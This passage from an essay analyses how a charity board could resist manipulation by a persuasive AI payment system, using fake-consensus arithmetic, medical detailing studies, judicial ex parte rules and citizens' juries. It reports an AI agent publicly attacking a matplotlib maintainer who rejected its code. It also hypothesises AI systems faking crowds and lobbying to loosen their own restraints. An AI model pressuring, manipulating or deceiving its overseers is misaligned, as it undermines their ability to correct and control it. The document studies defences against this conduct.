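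Like a common source, fake supporters make agreement less informative, and even a small chance of them is enough. Suppose an honest finance officer would endorse a good payment scheme with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.4. Twelve independent endorsements are then 2¹², or 4,096, times as likely for a good scheme as for a harmful one. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one operator invented all twelve and would have done so whatever the scheme was like. The ratio falls to

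(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8¹²) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4¹²) ≈ 7.8

Three endorsements from real, independent officers would be worth slightly more, since 2³ is 8. If the chance of fabrication is 5 percent, the dozen accounts are worth only about 2.3, little more than one real officer's endorsement.

The swarm argument is still uncertain as a forecast about elections. It describes what the technology makes possible more than what anyone has shown it doing to public opinion, and Mercier's argument that mass persuasion usually fails would also apply to swarms. If people learn to discount online crowds, a manufactured majority may have very little influence, but real majorities would lose influence too.

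Some of what a swarm would need already exists. In the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The agents were running independently and nobody had set them up to cooperate, though this was still far from a campaign to fake public opinion. A swarm aimed at the charity would have to convince one treasurer rather than an electorate, and a dozen accounts in a small professional forum might be enough.

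### Checking the person, then the proposal

The quickest check is to confirm a message through a channel the charity already trusts. If the secretary emails to say she now backs automatic payments, the treasurer calls her on the number he has used for years. He doesn't reply to the email, call a number given in it or accept an invitation to a video call. He checks any request to move money or change a supplier's bank details the same way. Board members can exchange numbers when they meet in person and keep the list on paper, because a payment system that maintains the staff directory could change an entry.

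The call takes two minutes, so the board can require it for every message that reports a vote or asks for a payment. A rule also spares the treasurer the awkwardness of appearing to distrust a friend. But the call establishes only who sent the message. The secretary may have written it herself after an AI system spent an hour persuading her.

Next, the board should give the twelve supportive posts no weight until someone has reached the people behind them, and then count people rather than accounts. The treasurer shouldn't rely on calling the three who offer their numbers, since the system may have steered him to its happiest users or to accomplices. He could pick three charities of a similar size from the public register, find their telephone numbers there or in old correspondence, and ask whether they use automatic payments and what has gone wrong. He should also ask how each formed its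 opinion, in case they all relied on the same vendor's briefing.

Even a verified colleague can be mistaken or dishonest, so the board still has to judge the proposal on its content, whoever endorses it. A reviewer at a software project does this by reading the code. The charity's board can do it by asking for the error records behind the claim that automatic approval has cut errors at other charities. If nobody can produce them, the board should give the claim no weight, even if the chair believes it. In principle, this check would work even against a patient impostor like Jia Tan, but a well-hidden flaw can get past a careful reader, as the backdoor did for weeks.

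Finally, the board should let outsiders inspect the proposal and easily report what they find. The member of the public in the AISI incident and Freund in the XZ case had no official duty to look, but they could because the software was open. A charity can't publish its bank statements, but it can give the auditor and a finance officer from another charity the proposed rules, the test results and a sample of past payments with names removed. Someone on the board must also be responsible for answering them within a few days, using an inbox that the payment system doesn't sort.

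Openness to outsiders carries a risk, because they can be false peers too. An invented expert might report a serious defect in the manual checks. The board can treat that report like any other and try to reproduce the defect from its own records.

### Contributors who need to be anonymous

Identity checks also shut out honest people. An employee at another charity may know that a similar payment scheme lost money, but could lose her job if her name came out. Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, some because they live under governments that punish them for their work or opinions. Reviewers may also want protection. Anthropic recounts that an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the matplotlib software library who had rejected its code.

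Excluding everyone who seems artificial would be worse than requiring names. In the teammate experiment, participants judged a teammate to be AI 462 times, and in 245 of those cases (53 percent) the teammate was human. A forum that acted on such suspicions would have expelled more people than machines. It would probably also have lost members for writing quickly or formally.

One possible compromise is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct real person without revealing which one. A trusted organization checks the person once, and the forum sees only the confirmation. This could stop one operator from posing as a dozen finance officers. It wouldn't stop a person from lending or selling the credential to an AI system. The organization that issues it may also hold a list that someone can steal or demand in court. Credentials that depend on a passport or an expensive phone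 would exclude people who have neither.

The charity can avoid most of these problems by asking for identity only where it affects the decision. Anyone who votes, approves a payment, changes a setting or counts as one of the board's independent references needs to be a verified person, but someone who only supplies a fact or an argument doesn't. If someone writes anonymously that a scheme failed at another charity in a particular year, the treasurer can check that charity's published accounts. If he finds the loss there, it doesn't matter who wrote the message. If there is nothing to check, he can ask the sender for a document or a date before the vote, and until he gets one, the message shouldn't count for or against the proposal.

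## Rules and professional norms fixed in advance

A treasurer whom the AI system has already convinced may see no point in calling the secretary back, even though the call takes only two minutes. Most safeguards share this weakness, because the people who apply them are the people the system is trying to persuade. A board can reduce the problem by adopting rules early, while nobody is pressing for an exception.

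Suppose the charity has a rule that raising the payment limit requires a board vote. Months later, the system persuades the finance manager that a higher limit would save a struggling supplier. She may believe this completely, but the decision now belongs to the board. The system would also have to persuade her to break the rule, and arguments about the supplier don't do that. The rule also lets her end the conversation. An AI can produce arguments faster than she can answer them, but she can say "I'm not allowed to" without answering any. If she raises the limit anyway, a colleague who checks the settings can see that there was no vote, without having to work out whether the system manipulated her, which she may not know herself.

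A rule works this way only if it is specific. Under a rule such as "Treat AI advice with caution," the finance manager would have to decide for herself what caution requires, and nobody could tell whether she had broken the rule.

### Limits on drug sales visits

Some of the best measurements of such rules come from medicine, because doctors have dealt with professional persuaders for decades. Drug companies send sales representatives to promote their products to doctors, often with small gifts or lunch, a practice called detailing. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* reviews eight studies of these visits. Five linked the visits to more prescribing, worse prescribing, higher spending or earlier awareness of the promoted drugs. The other three had mixed results.

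Doctors tend to think that drug promotion influences other doctors but not themselves. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed the first- and second-year residents in one university's internal medicine program, and 105 of 117 replied. Sixty-one percent said that promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed that other physicians were equally unaffected. These answers are hard to reconcile, since the residents are also each other's colleagues. A later review, *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians*, found the same belief in all 15 of its studies.

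The residents' principles did not protect them much either. Thirteen thought it inappropriate to accept conference lunches and 18 thought it inappropriate to accept pens, but all of them had accepted the gift they objected to. Yet more than two-thirds of all the residents thought it appropriate for a hospital to have rules about contact with drug companies. People who feel immune may still support a rule because they worry about everyone else. A chair who wants the treasurer's vote for a rule could appeal to that worry without telling him that he is gullible.

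That survey covered one program and relied on residents' self-reports. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) looked at what doctors actually prescribed. Some US teaching hospitals restricted drug company sales visits between 2006 and 2012. The study measured how prescribing changed among 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals after the restrictions began, and compared this with the change among 24,593 similar doctors who had no such policy, to account for national trends. The data covered 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drugs.

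Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9 percent of that share. Drugs that companies were not promoting in this way gained 0.84 points. The effect is modest, but it came from restricting salespeople and did not require doctors to get better at resisting them.

The details of the policy seem to have mattered a great deal. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centers that limited gifts, limited salespeople's access to the building and had explicit means of enforcement. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centers that lacked at least one of these elements. If the type of policy made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But the centers chose their own policies, and those with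 strict rules may have taken the problem more seriously in other ways too.

It is less clear whether a rule makes people harder to persuade once it no longer applies to them. Yeh, Austad and colleagues sampled 1,800 residents from 120 US medical schools for *Medical Schools’ Industry Interaction Policies Not Associated With Trainees’ Self-Reported Behavior*. The residents' self-reported dealings with drug companies were unrelated to the policies of the schools they had attended. But the review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* describes a study in which doctors from schools that restricted industry access were less likely to use new medicines. A board should probably assume that a rule protects people only where it applies.

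The same review also found that doctors took up new medicines less and more slowly where organizations restricted sales visits or marketing. This is a drawback when a new drug is better than the old one, though it is useful when the new drug is just an expensive copy. An editorial published with the Larkin study, quoted in Psychiatric News (2017), warned of the risks of restricting visits without replacing the education about new drugs that they provide. Some health systems send independent pharmacists to brief doctors instead. A charity that stops its payment system from promoting itself needs a similar replacement, such as a yearly briefing by the auditor on what automatic approval can now do.

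### The ban on private contact with judges

Courts have a stricter rule. Under the American Bar Association's model code of conduct, a judge may not discuss the substance of a pending case with one side while the other is absent, which lawyers call *ex parte* communication. The absent side can't correct a claim it never heard, and even a very able judge may not notice what is missing. The ban also lets a judge cut off a lawyer she knows well without offending him.

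It would be hard to count the verdicts this ban has improved, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than the case for the hospital rules does. Its exceptions are still useful to the charity. A judge may talk to one side about scheduling or an emergency, as long as nobody gains an advantage and she promptly tells the other side. If a forbidden letter reaches her anyway, she must tell both sides what it said and let them respond.

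These exceptions fit the rule suggested earlier, that any discussion of the system's own powers take place where all five members can read it. The payment system could still ask the treasurer privately about a missing invoice, but if it brought up its powers with him alone, he would forward the exchange to the others that day. Since a board has no opposing side, the member assigned to argue against the proposal should have time to reply before the vote.

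Some messages fall on both sides of this line. For example, "Manual approval delayed this payment by three days" is both a fact about an invoice and an argument for automatic approval. The board could have the system put all such delays in a monthly report to everyone. It should also define contact by subject rather than by channel, because a rule that mentions only meetings would not cover a chat window. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of drug marketing, finds that digital tools extend the reach of sales representatives.

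### An AI agent's attack on a maintainer

The widely used charting library matplotlib already had a rule about AI contributions when an AI agent publicly pressured Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers. In February 2026 the agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, offered a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. The project required a human in the loop for new code and had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing the task took him longer than doing it would have, because the point was to teach somebody.

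The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping. In a comment that Willison quotes, it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder." Even perfect code would not have served the rule's aims of bringing in new programmers and sparing volunteers' time. The agent's principle does sound fair, and a board that judges proposals on their content follows something like it.

The post persuaded many bystanders. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full exchange. He doesn't think these commenters were foolish, since checking every claim takes far more work than making it. A news site then covered the affair and attributed to him quotations that an AI had invented.

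The refusal stood. The bystanders had no say in what went into matplotlib, and Shambaugh could answer that he had followed a policy he shared with the other maintainers. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, so they would have rejected the code on its merits as well.

How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and that nobody reviewed the post before it went up. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and the agent could edit that file itself. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved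 it, and 5 percent that a human posed as an AI. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post and shut it down after Shambaugh asked.

Which of these is right matters little for the charity, because the person saying no would face the same pressure either way. The case is also weak evidence because Shambaugh never wavered, so it can't show whether the rule would have restrained a maintainer whom the agent had convinced. It does show the value of being able to refuse on behalf of a group, and Collin had little such backing at XZ Utils.

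Matplotlib's maintainers have also made their policy more explicit. An earlier version of the *Contributing guide* required that people who used AI understand and explain their changes, but it did not mention bots. The guide now lists bots and agents that interact directly with the project as an unacceptable use, which leaves much less room for dispute.

### Rules a board could adopt

The charity could limit how much the system argues for its own promotion. When researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared, but the more practical reason for a limit is the time it takes to check the system's claims. If each of the five members had one full-speed conversation a week for three months, with about 37 checkable claims in each, they would hear about 2,400 claims. At ten minutes per claim, checking them all would take 400 hours, compared with two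 hours for a one-page case containing a dozen claims.

The rule might allow the system to send one page every three months, to all members at once. Questions would be in writing and answered the next day, and everyone could read both. The limit has to cover everything the system and its agents send, including attachments, or ten agents could send a page each. A good proposal may need more detail than fits on a page, so payment records selected by the auditor could be exempt, since they let members check the argument without adding to it.

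Consumer law offers a model for waiting periods. In the United States, people who buy from a door-to-door seller can often cancel within three business days, but the sale stands if they do nothing. A board would be safer with the opposite default, under which an approval lapses unless members confirm it at a second meeting. Members whose enthusiasm has faded then wouldn't have to object to stop the decision.

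Written reasons slow people down a little and leave a record to check. But a member whom the AI system has persuaded can copy its reasons or ask it to write them for her. The board could require her to name the document behind each reason and say whether AI helped with the wording. Written reasons become more useful as they accumulate, because an auditor can notice patterns that a single request wouldn't show, such as nine in a row from the same source marked "urgent".

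The board could also adopt a proposal from LessWrong to keep the people who talk with a powerful AI apart from those who can act on its requests. At the charity, an assistant might work with the payment system all day without being able to approve payments or change settings. The treasurer could do both but would never talk to the system. Requests would reach him on a short form with the payee, amount and invoice number.

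This works only if the assistant passes on the request without the persuasion. Suppose the system convinces her with probability 0.3. If she then argues its case to the treasurer and he agrees with probability 0.6, a harmful request succeeds 18 percent of the time. That is twice the 9 percent risk with two signatories who each talk to the system and judge independently. If he sees only the form and the original invoice, and agrees with probability 0.1, the risk falls to 3 percent. The arrangement slows work, and the treasurer will know less about the system than the assistant he supervises does. He can learn some of what he misses by reading the system's error records.

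Judging by the hospitals, none of these rules will achieve much without enforcement. The auditor could compare the system's settings with the board's minutes each month and reverse any change that nobody authorized. Undoing the change is probably better than punishing the person who made it, because someone who fears punishment will hide that an AI fooled her.

### How exceptions accumulate

People usually weaken a good rule gradually, by making an exception for a sympathetic case and then getting a request for a similar one. In February 2026, Golin (2026) called a vote on copying matplotlib's AI policy into NuttX, an open-source operating system. The policy strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. The same day, another participant called this too stringent because non-native English speakers might want to use AI to describe their work to reviewers. His alternative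 wording warned that such content "can lead to" low-value submissions, and that users who posted them could be banned.

His concern was reasonable, but the new wording would have turned a prohibition into a warning for everyone. He also called automatic submission by agents a natural next step. Golin replied that the policy already allowed help with language, and declined to change it. Matplotlib's current guide handles the same problem by explicitly allowing translation and proofreading while still banning bots. A narrow exception like this is much safer than softer wording because people can still tell when someone has broken the rule.

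An AI system could keep asking for exceptions indefinitely. Suppose it requests one every month, and the board grants each request with probability 0.05. After two years, it has a 71 percent chance of having won at least one. The average number in force at that point is 1.2 if exceptions are permanent, but 0.15 if each lapses after three months. An expiry date therefore removes most of the problem even if the board is no better at refusing, though members may come to renew exceptions without thinking. Somebody should count the exceptions, as with emergency overrides.

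### Institutions that weaken from within

A rule can also stop working without anyone changing its wording. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that using AI weakens the habits institutions depend on, whether or not the AI performs well. If it is accurate, the people around it get less practice, seem less valuable, and stop passing on what they know. Someone also has to find and repair the damage from its mistakes. AI removes points at which a person would have stopped to think or objected, and it hides rules inside software. A patient whose insurer uses AI to reject bills may learn that she owes more but not why.

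At the charity, the two-person rule might stay in the handbook for years while the treasurer forgets how to read a supplier's contract and new staff never learn. The £5,000 threshold for checking a payment would become a setting that nobody could explain, so nobody would defend it when the system suggested raising it to £50,000. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that safeguards will prevent this, because people weaken them to make money or finish a job quickly.

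They support much of their case with argument rather than data. They do cite a survey in which 42 percent of people who had received careless AI-generated work from colleagues came to see the sender as less trustworthy. That loss of trust could matter on a board that relies on members to take one another's doubts seriously, but the survey was about bad output, not AI use in general.

Paul Horwitz reviewed the article for the law site Jotwell alongside a reply by Andrew Perlman, a law school dean. Perlman mainly objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. He argues that someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. Horwitz is more sympathetic to the article, but he thinks the institutional decay began earlier, when leaders of newspapers and universities gave up their own rules under pressure, and that AI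 is speeding it up.

Perlman's question is fair for the charity, whose staff may have approved invoices carelessly long before they had an AI system. To find out whether their checking is getting better or worse, the board could have staff process payments by hand for one week each year and record how long this takes and how many planted false invoices they catch. If the results get worse every year, Hartzog and Silbey are probably right about this charity, and it should leave more of the work to people.

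### Making rules hard to loosen

The most direct attack on a rule is to persuade the people who can rewrite it. Suppose the charity requires four votes out of five to give the system power over payments, but only three to change its rules. Three persuaded members can repeal the four-vote requirement and then pass the proposal under the new rule. With *p* at 0.3, this raises the risk from 3.1 percent to 16.3 percent, the same as if the charity had never required a fourth vote.

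Changing a rule should therefore take at least as many votes as the rule itself requires, and preferably more time and more people. If the board had to approve the change by four votes at each of two meetings three months apart, the risk would be between 0.1 percent, if members decided afresh at the second meeting, and 3.1 percent, if everyone who gave way at the first stayed persuaded. Also requiring the consent of an outsider who gives way independently with probability 0.3 would reduce the higher figure to 0.9 percent. In England and Wales, a charitable company already needs the regulator's consent to change its purposes.

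| Change | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Reduce the system's powers or its contact with members | Three of five, at once |
| Grant an exception | Four of five, lapsing after three months |
| Loosen a rule about the system | Four of five at two meetings three months apart, plus the auditor's consent |
| Change this table | The same as loosening a rule |

Slow amendment protects bad rules as well as good ones. If the system had already won over the board when the rules were written, a high threshold would make the results of that influence hard to undo. The table therefore makes it easy to reduce the system's powers and hard to increase them. The board must judge each change by its effect on those powers, not by how strict it sounds. For example, a motion to require four signatures on every manual payment sounds strict, but it belongs in the third row because it would make human approval so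 slow that automatic approval became the only practical choice.

The system also shouldn't campaign about the rules that restrain it. After the attack, Shambaugh asked AI agents not to comment on matplotlib's AI policy. He expected the policy to change as AI became more capable and reliable, but he wanted the maintainers and their community to decide when. The charity's board could likewise review its rules on a fixed date each year, using the auditor's figures, so that a request from the system never triggers a review.

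## When to use juries, citizens' assemblies and other deliberative bodies

The payment system has had months to learn what persuades each of the five board members. For a few important questions, the charity could instead ask people the system has never dealt with. Governments have experimented for decades with choosing ordinary citizens by lot, giving them evidence and time, and asking them what should happen. Political scientists call such a group a minipublic.

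Minipublics differ mainly in size and in what they produce. A citizens' jury has up to about two dozen members, who try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger and usually meets for longer. British Columbia's had about 160 members and met over successive weekends. A Deliberative Poll brings together several hundred people, who talk in small groups and then fill in confidential questionnaires without trying to agree. Unlike an ordinary committee, minipublics have randomly selected members, balanced evidence, a facilitator, and a short term.

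### Strangers chosen by lot

Drawing jurors by lot, as with board members, makes them hard to target in advance, especially if the pool is large. Suppose the charity draws twelve jurors from 2,000 donors, volunteers and beneficiaries, and the system has already won over 100 of them. The chance that most of the jurors come from those 100 is less than one in a million. Once the charity has drawn the names, the system has only days to find out who the jurors are and what would persuade them.

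Bodies that sit for longer lose some of this protection. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), a draft paper, warns that randomly selected bodies, as currently designed, risk becoming as insular and corrupt as elected legislatures. It proposes large, short-lived juries that only choose among options put forward by elected politicians.

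As with the board, a lottery helps much less once the system has reached the whole pool. If its newsletters have convinced 40 percent of the 2,000, there is a 16 percent chance that at least seven of the twelve jurors arrive convinced. If the newsletters have convinced 60 percent, the chance is 67 percent. The jury is then useful only if deliberation can correct a mistake its members arrived with.

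### A jury on a rainforest road

Niemeyer (2011), in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation*, argues from two case studies that deliberation can correct distortions in what people say they want, whether these come from deliberate manipulation or from too much attention to emotive symbols.

The clearest example in Niemeyer's work is a jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through tropical rainforest in northeastern Australia. In 2000, twelve local people spent four days considering what to do with the road. According to Participedia, they visited it with engineers, questioned witnesses for two days and wrote a report. Before and after deliberating, they ranked five options ranging from paving the road to closing it. Closure rose from last place to first. In *Deliberation in the wilderness* (2004), Niemeyer concluded that symbolic arguments from political interests had divided people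 who largely agreed about the environment, and that these arguments lost influence during the four days.

On this account, deliberation mostly leaves people's values unchanged and helps them make choices that fit those values again. For example, a donor who wants a charity's money to reach the people it serves might favor automatic payments because a campaign has presented every human check as a delay. After seeing the error records, she could vote against automatic payments because she still wants the money to reach those people.

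Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, offer a way to judge whether the earlier opinion was the distorted one without knowing the right answer. After good deliberation, people who share the same reasons should prefer the same options, and people who disagree about the options should be able to trace this to different reasons. The test can detect confusion, but it could miss a false belief that a briefing gave to every juror, because their reasons and preferences could still be consistent. The Bloomfield jury also had only twelve members, and the manipulation it overcame was a public campaign from before it met; nobody tried to manipulate the jurors individually during the four days.

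### A weekend in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of opposing experts. A control group of 844 answered the same questionnaires without attending.

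Of the 47 proposals discussed, 26 sharply divided the parties at the start. The two parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of those 26, and the control group hardly changed. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 percent. Republican support for protecting people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that warmth toward the other party also rose, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

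Participants moved left on four of the issues and right on the economy, so a simple partisan tilt in the materials seems an unlikely explanation. But the experiment measured division between the parties, which can also shrink when both accept the same error, and nobody was trying to manipulate the participants.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants' new opinions had largely reverted by July 2020, and that deliberation appeared to have no long-term effect on policy views compared with the control group. They reply that a consultation is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, so later fading doesn't undermine it. That is reasonable, but the fading complicates the case for waiting periods. The effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI also faded over a similar number of months, so a long enough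 delay may weaken a careful judgment as well as a manipulated one. The charity should therefore record its jury's reasons before the jurors go home.

In a 2019 article in *Science*, John Dryzek and colleagues argued more generally that ordinary people deliberate well when they have balanced information, expert testimony and a facilitator. Niemeyer and Fishkin were among the coauthors, so the article isn't independent support for their findings.

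### Groups that become more extreme

Sunstein (1999) argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which would lead us to expect the opposite of what happened in Dallas. For example, people who mildly favor gun control are likely to favor it strongly after talking to one another.

He gives two causes. When a group already leans toward a view, most of the arguments its members can think of support that view, so each member hears new reasons for it and few against it. People also adjust their positions so that the others will think well of them. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. They were wrong less than 1 percent of the time on their own, but 36.8 percent of the time when everyone else in the room, secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer.

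If the payment system has persuaded most of a jury's members in advance, Sunstein's two mechanisms would make them more certain. Fishkin and colleagues reply that their design blocks both. Briefings and expert panels supply arguments the group wouldn't have produced by itself, and moderators make sure these come up. Participants never vote by a show of hands, so they have less reason to follow the crowd. Sunstein had already conceded in a footnote that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and he attributed this to the organizers' materials.

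The two sides disagree about what discussion does when people are left to themselves, but both think outside evidence can change the result. Whoever chooses the evidence therefore has a great deal of power.

Sources disagree about how much discussion adds to the evidence jurors receive. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a blog post, cites a study of the Bloomfield jury to argue that balanced evidence is enough. It adds that jurors lose their independence when they talk, so discussion can magnify a single flawed argument. Both may be partly right, since the Bloomfield jurors did more than read information. They saw the road and questioned witnesses, knowing that they would have to write a report together. In Burdea and Woon's experiment,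 discussion helped groups with hard claims and hurt them with easy ones. A jury could get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by voting privately after hearing the evidence and again after discussing it.

### Why anyone else should accept the answer

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the rest of the public has no good reason to defer to even a well-run minipublic. Its members resemble the public when they are selected, but by the end they know things and hold opinions that most people don't. A citizen who disagrees with them can't tell whether she would have changed her mind too, and she can't vote them out. If people obey policies without being convinced of them, those policies may also drift away from what people can accept.

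The objection is stronger if a jury could be captured. A captured jury could be more useful to a manipulator than a forum full of false peers, because its members are real people who believe what they say.

Defenders answer that nobody can study every issue, so people must trust somebody, and a group of ordinary citizens with nothing to gain may deserve more trust than a party or a campaign. This reply is good only if outsiders can see how the organizers ran the process. A better reply is to ask for less deference. Niemeyer thinks a minipublic's benefits could spread to the wider public if it passes on its reasons as well as its preferred outcome.

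There is some evidence that giving voters an assembly's findings and arguments helps them. Suiter, Muradova and colleagues tested this in a survey (*Scaling up Deliberation*, 2021) before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy, which followed a deliberative assembly's recommendations. Respondents who received information about the assembly and its findings learned more about the policy. Reading its statements for and against also increased their empathy for the other side. Voters who read both statements can still disagree with the assembly, which answers much of Lafont's objection.

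It is less clear whether minipublics make decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) points out that earlier studies ignored the damage that may follow when officials reject a minipublic's recommendation. Before the jury meets, the board should therefore say what it will do with the answer.

### Organizers, experts and summaries

An AI system that can't predict who will serve on a jury can still try to influence the jury's organizers. There are few of them, the AI can identify them early, and every juror depends on them. Enlarging the jury from 12 people to 500 doesn't solve this problem, because a misleading briefing from the organizers would reach all 500.

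Jurors sometimes notice when they are being steered. *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) quotes a member of a jury on storing nuclear waste in South Australia, who said that those in favor kept pushing for one answer and that "the more they pushed, the more the jury became suspicious." The process backfired on the government that had set it up. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account of clumsy pressure, and jurors who didn't notice they were being steered couldn't have complained about it.

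Organizers can have considerable control over a forum without pressuring participants. *Understanding Deliberative Citizens* (Niemeyer, Ayirtman and Hartz-Karp, 2013) describes a one-day forum on an aging bridge in Fremantle, Western Australia, where about 200 residents sat at 25 tables. Main Roads, the state agency responsible for the bridge, had drawn up the six options and identified three problems, all concerning safety and engineering. Each table typed its views into a computer. A six-person team from Main Roads, industry and the community condensed these views into themes and collated the questions for the experts.

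By the end of the day, residents cared less about the old bridge's heritage and more about safety. They may well have been right, since ships could hit the bridge. But the shift also matched the agency's description of the problem, and the before-and-after surveys can't show whether the risk itself or that description changed residents' minds. The forum had some good safeguards, such as recording strongly held minority views at each table and having each person rank the options privately at the start and the end.

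A facilitator who summarizes everyone's views has more power than any one member. A resident who made a point at her table reached about nine people. The summarizing team decided which points reached all 200, in what words, and which questions the experts had to answer. A summary of 25 conversations is also harder for members to dispute than a colleague's opinion, because they heard only one of those conversations. *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy* criticizes minipublics for using procedures that condense very different views into a few statements of consensus.

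The person who sets the order of votes can have even more power. Suppose three groups of jurors, equal in size, rank three policies for the charity:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manual approval | Automatic for small sums | Fully automatic |
| B | Automatic for small sums | Fully automatic | Manual approval |
| C | Fully automatic | Manual approval | Automatic for small sums |

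If everyone votes sincerely, manual approval beats the small-sums policy by two groups to one, the small-sums policy beats full automation, and full automation beats manual approval. A facilitator who wants full automation can put the other two to a vote first. Manual approval wins that vote and then loses to full automation. The facilitator can make any of the three win by changing the order of the votes.

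Discussion can remove this power without producing agreement. The three policies range from less automation to more, and only group C ranks the middle one, the small-sums policy, last. If its members come to see that policy as a partial version of what they want, they will rank it second, and it will then beat both of the others whatever the order of votes. Niemeyer and Dryzek say that good deliberation should produce this kind of shared understanding of the choices. Until the jury reaches it, jurors should compare every pair of options so that nobody gains from choosing the order.

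### AI mediators and AI questioners

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the best-known attempt to use an AI as the summarizer, a system they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants wrote their opinions privately, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would endorse. Participants then criticized the draft, and the system revised it.

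*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) describes a study of this approach in which people preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones and moved toward the same side of the argument. The paper also notes that large in-person assemblies are slow and expensive, which explains much of the interest in automating them.

A statement's popularity is a poor measure of how well it resists manipulation. The easiest way to win everyone's endorsement may be to leave out an objection that only one person raised, and on the charity's jury that could be the objection that matters. The AI has also read everyone's private opinions, which a persuader would need in order to tailor a message to each juror. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that AI summaries may omit essential details or distort meaning. They point to another method, in which an AI produces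 several statements that together meet a mathematical definition of representing the group's range of opinion. That seems safer for a jury, because a minority can keep its own statement.

Later research has tried AI in other roles. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can reproduce some of the effects of a face-to-face Deliberative Poll online. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested an AI that is used only before the group discussion starts.

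The 1,173 American participants read a neutral introduction to one of three disputed policies, such as live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked about their views, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

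The chatbot modestly improved the discussions. About 62 percent of the groups that used it scored higher for quality than the median group that watched the video. Only groups whose members disagreed benefited. Writing alone didn't improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. The board's practice of writing down first judgments is still useful as a record, but it is unlikely to make members more open-minded.

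The same AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions for features such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. However, a check against another model and a sample of human ratings supported its scores. The experiment did not measure whether groups reached better decisions or became harder to manipulate.

Its results on opinion change are more relevant to the board. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of those who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote and 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, ratings in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same directions. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the chatbot hadn't steered people. But they had designed it to be neutral, and they stress that ordinary commercial chatbots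 are different. Questions can steer people too, so a juror might not notice any difference in seven minutes with a chatbot built with a hidden aim. The charity could get some of the benefit more safely by having a human volunteer ask the same questions.

### A jury for the charity

A jury of twelve that sits for four days takes 48 days of people's time. At £100 a day, that is £4,800 before the charity pays for a room, a facilitator or any witnesses. Preparing the evidence could take months. This is far too much effort for a change in the payment limit. A jury makes sense for a decision that affects many people outside the board, depends partly on values, would be hard to reverse and can wait. One question that might qualify for this charity is whether any AI system should ever be able to release donors' money without a person's approval. The case for a jury is stronger if the board has a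 personal stake in the answer or has already spent a year being persuaded by the system.

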